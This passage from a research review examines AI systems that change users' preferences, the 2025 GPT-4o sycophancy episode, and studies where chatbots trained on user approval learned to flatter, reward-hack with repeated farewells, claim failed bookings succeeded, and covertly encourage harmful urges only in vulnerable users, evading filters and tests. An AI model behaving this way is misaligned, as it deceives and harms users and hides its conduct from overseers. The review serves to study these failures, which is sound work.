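The appendix gives an example with the same payoffs. A digital personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, but she doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone. Because the payoffs are identical in the two cases, no formula that uses only the payoffs can give both answers. The designers need to know something else, such as whether the influence works by deceiving the person, and decide how much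 it matters.

### Holding people to their first preferences

An apparently safe solution is to learn what a person wants at the start and score all of the agent's actions by those initial preferences. An agent trained this way should gain nothing by changing the person's later preferences, because they don't affect its score, so Bob's feed would leave his preferences alone.

But suppose that Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is then to keep showing them to him. If he lost interest one day, the system would try to draw him back in, because it would still be optimizing for his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist in the meantime and he would ask for more of the same.

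Lock-in is sometimes welcome. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier instruction, and she may be grateful next week, but it also overrules an adult's decision about what to eat.

Scoring an agent by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he becomes a poet he hates it. An assistant scored by his original preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him working as one, even though he now rates every day at −10.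 Changing his preferences doesn't lower the assistant's score, so it has no incentive to avoid doing so.

### Short and long horizons

Influencing Bob increases total reward only when the horizon is at least three steps, so a designer might limit the feed's horizon to one or two. Shorter horizons help in two ways. An agent can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if it plans at most five steps ahead. And where influence initially lowers reward, as it does with Bob, a short horizon may leave too little time to recover the loss.

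However, some ways of influencing a user bring an immediate reward. Suppose an ordinary news article earns a feed 2 points, and a clickbait article with a misleading headline earns 3 if the reader still trusts the feed. After the clickbait, she stops trusting it, and anything it shows her earns 0.5. A feed that plans one step ahead compares 3 with 2 and chooses the clickbait. A feed that plans two steps ahead compares 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 for showing the clickbait now with 2 + 3 = 5 for showing an ordinary article now and the clickbait next, so it shows the ordinary article. If it makes a new two-step plan before every article, it will postpone the clickbait each time and never show it.

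Here the longer horizon protects the reader, because the feed's objective then includes the trust it would lose. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. But a longer horizon could also let a feed learn slower strategies, such as building a habit that keeps people coming back. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether real recommenders have learned such strategies.

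This complicates learning from return visits. They may be better evidence than scrolling of what a person wants on reflection, but a feed that maximises them has to be optimised over days or weeks, which leaves more time for changes in her preferences to increase its reward. PEARL, the exercise app, raises a similar issue. Its reward covered 24 hours, and its designers suspect that it did worse because it ignored habits. A longer horizon would reward the app for changing its users' habits, which in this case is what they had signed up for.

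No range of horizons in between is safe, either. In one constructed example, influencing the person gives a reward of -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward than doing nothing only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A real feed can influence people in many ways at once, each favored over its own range of horizons, so a horizon that rules out one may permit another.

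A very short horizon also doesn't help people whose preferences have already changed. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist today, a feed that looks one step ahead will choose the content that scores 100 now over leaving him alone, which scores −100. That keeps him a conspiracy theorist, even though the feed didn't plan to make him one.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives. They differ in which version of the person scores the agent's actions:

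| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Makes it worthwhile to turn her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still change her for the worse |
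| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the agent leaves her natural development unchanged | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for one step only | Permits clickbait, preserves earlier influence and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designers consider the right one | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change her into another |
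| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence people. Even with a horizon of one, it favours showing Bob the conspiracy theories, because he will be a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges the feed. The reward is then 100, compared with 10 if the feed does not influence him. The objective sounds reasonable because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. It also resembles training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer.

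The natural shifts objective is based on how the person would have developed on her own, which is meant to avoid lock-in. This works for Bob, who would have stayed uninterested in conspiracy theories, but not for Derek. He would have kept dreaming of poetry even if nobody had encouraged him, so the agent still makes him a poet.

With privileged reward, the designers can get both cases right by favouring Bob's current preferences and the preferences Diana has after exercise. But a social media feed influences the hobbies, travel plans and politics of millions of people, and nobody can choose the right preferences to favour for each person on every such question.

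### Influence that nobody objects to

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. It rests on a property called unambiguous desirability, which a policy π has if no version of the person would have preferred the agent to do nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

*EU*_θ is the total reward that version θ expects from a policy, judging every step by its own standards, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, the agent must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This second condition, called Pareto efficiency, stops the agent from doing nothing when another policy would be better for every version.

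The rule allows influence as long as every version of the person agrees that it is an improvement. A tutor could teach someone to enjoy algebra if she would approve both before and after. But one dissenting version is enough to block an action. Bob as he is now gives ten steps of inaction a score of 100, and each step of conspiracy content lowers that score by 110. The feed must therefore leave him alone, however much the other Bob would have enjoyed the content. Diana's numbers are the same, so her personal trainer is never allowed to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action passes the test, this may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all.

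An example in their appendix suggests that the test can also be too lenient. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this policy as the one their rule selects, though they find it hard to say whether it is acceptable. Charlie is better off by his original standards, since he now drinks the amount he wanted, but by his new standards he is anxious and still missing his target. His score for his own situation has fallen from −1 to −5. The policy passes because even the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one, and the rule doesn't take into account whether he would rather not have become anxious.

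### Acceptable help without a theory of the best

The examples in the paper are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs themselves, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not that the failures are common. The agent is also given an exact model of how each person's preferences would change, which no real system has. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, because the conflict between versions of a person remains even when the agent has complete information about them.

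Some of the objectives also depend on knowing what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is hard to define for a feed. In the clickbait example, the paper counts showing ordinary news as inaction and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. For Twitter, the chronological timeline is an obvious candidate, and both Twitter experiments used it as their baseline. But the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed, and therefore what that timeline showed. A designer who measured against it would underestimate the algorithm's total influence.

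Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that agents could help people whose preferences change. People already help their friends and children in ways that most of us find acceptable, although nobody has a theory of what is best for a person who changes. They also compare the problem to voting. Mathematicians have proved that no method of combining many people's preferences satisfies every reasonable requirement, but societies still hold elections. An agent could likewise make acceptable trade-offs even if it isn't maximising the right formula.

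This reply is reasonable, but someone still has to judge which influence is acceptable. A friend who nudges Diana off the couch knows her well, can see when she is annoyed, and has to live with the consequences of being wrong. A feed has none of these restraints unless its designers find substitutes. The company that runs the feed also isn't a neutral judge, because it profits from engagement.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the same formal model but reaches a more permissive view. It accepts that the right objective is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count, and that caution alone would leave the agent with almost nothing to do. It also holds that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad, so designers should ask how to evaluate and govern it.

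The two papers agree more than this suggests. Carroll and colleagues also write that most systems used by people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, and that ignoring the problem does more harm than good. They add that their own model leaves out people's preferences about how they want to change. Its reward functions score the agent's actions but can't directly score the change from one state of mind to another. Diana could tell her trainer on a good day to ignore her complaints on bad ones, and PEARL's participants had volunteered for its messages. Bob never asked his feed to change his mind about anything. Asking for such permission in advance would separate these cases, but it wouldn't settle every case, because someone may give permission and then try to withdraw it, as Alice did.

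## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbots often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Pressing one seems to be better evidence of what a user wants than time spent scrolling, because the user is deliberately giving an opinion. But users usually press the button right after reading the answer, before they can know whether the advice was good, and they may like an answer simply because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these reactions, and it withdrew that version within days.

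### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and pushed them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the episode, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

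OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

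Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. It calls this an early assessment, and neither post reports a test that removed one change at a time, so it's uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

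### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small live trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the good reactions in the trial.

The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, like Cursor's live test of Composer, it partly measured the same reactions that OpenAI had trained the model to earn. User feedback did help OpenAI notice the problem over the weekend, so people could apparently tell that something was wrong. Someone may enjoy praise in one answer and still dislike a chatbot that praises everything, but a thumbs-up records only their reaction to that answer.

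OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block the launch of any model that behaved badly, even if its live trial looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early, announce even subtle updates, and offer a choice of personalities.

Another plan was to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. As with recommendation feeds, this could discourage flattery that loses users' trust, but it could also reward a chatbot for making users dependent on it.

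### Chai and Meta

Chai Research had used its customers' behaviour more directly two years earlier. Its app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company made these characters more engaging. It labelled past replies by what the user did next, such as continuing to write or pressing a button to get a different reply. The company trained a small model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

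The chatbot's own weights stayed the same, but ranking alone can greatly change what people see. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the ranking model always picks a flattering one if there is one. When it chooses from four replies, the user gets flattery 59% of the time. With 16 replies, that rises to 97%.

Chai compared three ranking models with the unranked chatbot over 30 days, using new users:

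| What the ranking model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that the length of a visit can be a poor guide to its value. However, people may return out of habit or loneliness, and Chai didn't measure whether those who returned were better off. The percentages are also relative, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 were still active instead of 10. The paper is unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

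In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that users could attach to its messages. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on the reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on the reward for safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

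In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the middle weight on the heart reward than to the version without that reward, and 28% more to the version with the highest weight. Only about one message in a thousand normally gets a heart, so even the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. These results conflict with the claim in the paper's introduction that training maintained both.

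When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model started repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model could earn hearts by saying goodbye. This was reward hacking, and it was easy to spot because the farewells looked silly. Answers that encourage harmful behavior could be much harder to spot if only a few users get them.

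### Four settings with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how harmful such training could become. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

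The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave ten of each. They trained the model on both groups and used the updated version in the next round, much as a company might repeatedly release and retrain a chatbot.

| Setting | Simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage the urge |
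| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and she can't see the error | Say the booking succeeded, talk her out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that she is more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals her views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

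Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and suggested how to hide it.

The advice setting is the only one of the four where the model could increase its reward by changing what the user did. Simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and could then give higher ratings, so training gave the model an incentive to influence them, even though each conversation lasted only two turns. In the other settings, the model mostly exploited users' existing reactions. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which changes a person more deeply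 and lastingly.

The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and didn't produce much more harm than one or two turns did. The study therefore offers little evidence about slower manipulation, such as building dependence over months. Still, as with clickbait, optimising over a short horizon led to harm.

### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would appreciate hearing an uncomfortable truth from a therapist. The researchers therefore mixed users who rated encouragement highly with users who preferred advice to stop. The model also received notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, that described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

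Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A simple example with invented ratings shows why:

| Policy | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from others (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

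If the model had to treat everyone alike, it would do best by being honest. When it can tell the groups apart, encouraging the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.10. The other 98% get the same answers as before, so the model loses no points with them. The gain is 5 points for each vulnerable user, however few there are, though a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

The model also needs fairly strong evidence that a user is vulnerable. If the chance of that is *q*, encouragement earns 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average and honest advice earns 4*q* + 8(1 − *q*), so encouragement earns more only when *q* is above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue in the notes would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise *q* that far.

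In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the researchers removed all differences from the notes and opening messages, so the model could identify the vulnerable users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. In another follow-up, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullible users. A model can use any trait that predicts approval as a cue, even one that no reviewer would think to check.

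In one sense, this model was very good at personalisation, because it learned what each kind of user would approve of. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain cue.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If the model gives harmful answers to 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Standard tests are even less likely to find it, because their questions don't include notes about a gullible user. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, models trained with only exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference.

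Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. In 20 attempts, the model only once advised him not to take it. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

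### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of answers that people had compared for harm, which made up to 75% of the training data in some runs. In the therapy setting, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard was working.

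They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. In the first, the model judged only whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. In the second, it applied a long list of principles, and in the third, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

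In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming success. The model then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these answers, although its instructions stated that users couldn't see errors and that hiding an error was deception. This behavior may be worse for users, because they will eventually discover a false confirmation but may never learn that the tool failed if they decide against the trip.

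The therapy and politics results are more surprising because the filter did remove most of the harmful conversations there. The borderline ones that remained still moved the model in the same direction, and it later produced answers the filter would have rejected.

Discarding a conversation does nothing to make bad behaviour less likely, as with the broken tool calls that Cursor discarded. The fourth filter should have fixed this by turning rejected conversations into negative examples, but it did not.

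### Could this happen with real users?

The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers had told them to. For example, the researchers wrote in the instructions for a vulnerable overspender that she wanted the chatbot to affirm her decision to overspend. They therefore assumed that some people would reward such answers, and studied how training on those people's ratings would affect a chatbot.

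Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough. This is a good reply for the therapy setting, where they tested it, and such a minority is plausible because people like sycophantic advice. For the advice setting, they only suggest that the same thing could happen. Their argument doesn't depend on a minority in the booking setting, because none of the users can see what the tool did.

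The settings also made bad behaviour unusually easy to learn. The booking tool failed every time, and the model's instructions noted that users wouldn't know about an error unless the model mentioned it. The simulated user's instructions said she disliked errors. In the advice setting, harmful choices always turned out well in the short term.

The researchers concede that some of this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it would. They also used the user's rating as the only reward in training, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined approval with other rewards. The study is better evidence of the kind of behaviour that training on approval encourages than of how much of it a commercial chatbot would show.

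To check whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct was unusually easy to corrupt, the researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found the same problem. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards. A more capable model might be better at resisting this kind of training, or at recognising which users are vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues didn't test with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of training a chatbot to exploit people. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues argue that deceiving paid raters is harder than deceiving users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater.

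Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed, but offer no direct evidence. Such apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

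### When the model can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the targeting with a different model and found that it depended on the information available to the model. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half.

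The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the poster in half of the posts. The researchers counted how often the model told posters they weren't in the wrong and didn't point out any fault of theirs.

When the model had information during training about which users wanted validation, it mostly learned to target them. At least 96% of the time, it sided with posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It judged other posters who were at fault more strictly than it had before training.

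When the users' wishes were hidden, the model became more lenient with everyone. It sided with at-fault posters about three to four percentage points more often for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. With no validation-seekers, training barely changed this rate.

Zhang and colleagues use signal-detection theory to check whether the model had become worse at recognising fault or simply readier to agree. If *H* is how often it sides with posters who weren't at fault and *F* is how often it sides with those who were, the two measures are

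$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower *c* means that it agrees more readily. The original model sided with 61% of the blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, so *d′* was about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07. The fitted trends imply that with half the training users seeking validation, these figures would become about 79% and 49%. *c* falls to about −0.39, while *d′* rises slightly to 0.81.

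So the model could still tell the two groups apart, but it told many more people that they had done nothing wrong. Users could do little to correct this by telling the model they wanted honesty. When at-fault posters asked it to say so directly if they were wrong, the training still made it 11 points more likely to take their side, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask.

Hiding information about users therefore may not solve the problem, since it can replace strong flattery of a few people with milder flattery of everyone. This milder flattery is also a drawback of pooled learning, because someone who wants frank advice gets a model shaped partly by other people's wish for approval.

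These results again came from simulated users and a small model. Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other groups had trained to be empathetic. Five of the six usable ones sided more often than their base models with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted this for two models, but the prediction held for only one. The empathetic models also differed from their base models in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on approval.

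### Using approval more cautiously

Developers can reduce the role of users' approval without ignoring it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot already in public use, gives several reasons for doing so. It reports that people often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over useful questions. People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them or says goodnight, so the model learns to favour flattery.

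The predictions also have less obvious flaws. Some uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and making images, attract different proportions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the predictor can guess the rating by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. It also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores when ranking possible replies. That gives approval less influence, but Chai's results suggest that ranking can still change a chatbot's behaviour considerably.

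A developer could also check whether a reward encourages sycophancy before training on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. For example, if 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 40% of its highest-scoring answers are, the developer should expect training to increase sycophancy.

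But an overall check could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 98% of users dislike being encouraged to do something harmful, such encouragement will be rare among the highest-scoring answers overall, even if it appears in most of the highest-scoring answers for the other 2%. The developer would have to check those users separately, and might not know who they are. The test by Zhang and colleagues partly avoids this difficulty because it compares the model's answers with other people's verdicts, not with the user's approval.

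## What personalised and agreeable chatbots do to their users

Simulated users can reward flattery, but they can't show how a chatbot affects people's relationships or habits, so researchers have run trials with thousands of participants. None of the chatbots in these trials used live reinforcement learning to adapt to their users. Most of the personalised ones relied on notes or memories in the prompt, and the researchers decided in advance how warm or agreeable the others would be. The trials can therefore show how people respond to personalised or agreeable chatbots, but not how personalised or agreeable a chatbot would become if it kept training on their reactions.

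### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a preregistered trial published by Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their lives, personality and values. For one group, a language model turned the answers into a written profile, which was included in the chatbot's prompt. For another group, the prompt contained a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated after each day. The control group's chatbot had access only to what people told it in the current conversation. In the two personalised groups, the chatbot was instructed to tailor its answers without revealing that it had the profile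 or summary.

The paper reports effects as Cohen's *d*:

$$d=\hat\beta/\sigma_e$$

Here β̂ is the estimated difference and σₑ is the typical variation in people's answers that the statistical model doesn't explain. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For questions that participants answered every day, the model already accounts for each person's usual level, so *d* is larger than it would be if the researchers had divided by the full variation between people.

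The table shows how the two personalised groups differed from the control group on the five main questions:

| Measure | Memory (*d*) | Survey (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the chatbot | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort with asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
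| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the second measure, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible ones. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the control (*d* = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey), so the lack of effects isn't because they failed to notice the personalisation. But the researchers had planned for 1,140 participants in order to detect effects of 0.30, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

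Repeated use made more difference. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, while the averages of the three groups differed by at most 0.06. People also found the chatbot more competent and useful each day, and described their conversations as more intimate, whether or not it had any information about them.

However, the trial can't fully separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of the topics. The list of topics begins with the ideal relationship and ends with past hurts and difficult conversations. If participants took them in that order, the later conversations would have been more intimate anyway. The trial also had no group that spent the five days without a chatbot.

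### The differences that remained

Only one effect of personalisation remained significant after correction for testing many planned outcomes. People in the survey group ended the study more comfortable asking an expert for advice than people in the control group (*d* = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues say that comfort with human advisers held steady in the survey group and fell in the other two. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a person. This explanation is speculative, and the estimate seems to measure the difference between comfort with experts and comfort with chatbots. Comfort with chatbots was slightly lower in the survey group, so the group's advantage in comfort with experts alone would be about 0.23 points instead of 0.30.

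The remaining differences come from exploratory tests without such a correction. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less ready to take the chatbot's advice (*d* = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey). The survey group closed about half of the gap by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But the memory chatbot had no memories on the first day. They acknowledge in a footnote that its instructions to personalise could explain the difference, and such instructions could also explain it in the survey group.

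The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the memory chatbot. It averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 in the control group, though this overall difference just missed significance. People may thus have revealed more to the memory chatbot without feeling that the conversation was more intimate. They also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in the household-object task (*d* = 0.17), which is harmless in itself but fits a general willingness to go along with the chatbot.

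By the end of the study, people in all three groups found it more acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things or to seek friendship from one. The two personalised groups had become less accepting of seeking advice from a chatbot than the control group, the opposite of what one would expect if personalisation made chatbots more seductive.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Personalisation may matter less than how a chatbot treats people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of their own to try to build a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

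The researchers controlled this through the model's internal calculations, because a user can talk a chatbot out of following an instruction. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction *v* in which these numbers shift when the model becomes more relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here *h* is the original list of numbers and λ is the dose. Five versions had doses ranging from −1, the coldest, to +1, the warmest, with the unaltered model at 0.

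In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and begun to like the cold ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

People were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, a sign of attachment that grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Most of the growth came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that they were about to lose the chatbot when the study ended. People with the warm versions also became keener to seek AI companionship in future.

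Over a month, a chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference to users' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking for the chatbot rose or fell, and whether they came to miss it more or less. About 23% liked it less but missed it more, which they treat as a sign of growing dependence. That share alone is weak evidence, since a quarter of people would fall into this group if both ratings drifted at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

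Half-strength warmth was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28 on the same scale.

The trial also gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. As at DeepMind, memory had little effect. It raised people's ratings of the chatbot as a friend by 3 points on a 100-point scale, while warmth raised them by 14. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised, so users' sense that a chatbot knows them is poor evidence that it does.

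### Which personalisation people prefer

A different kind of personalisation might have had more effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared personalising chatbots through prompts with personalising them through training. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models based on Meta's Llama without knowing which was which.

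| Model | Chosen for best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a learned code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on other people's ratings produced three-quarters of the gain, and fitting the model to the individual added only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The prompted model did worst, largely because it wrote shorter answers. Prompting had matched training for the simulated user of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The results may differ because real people's tastes are harder to describe than a simulated user's.

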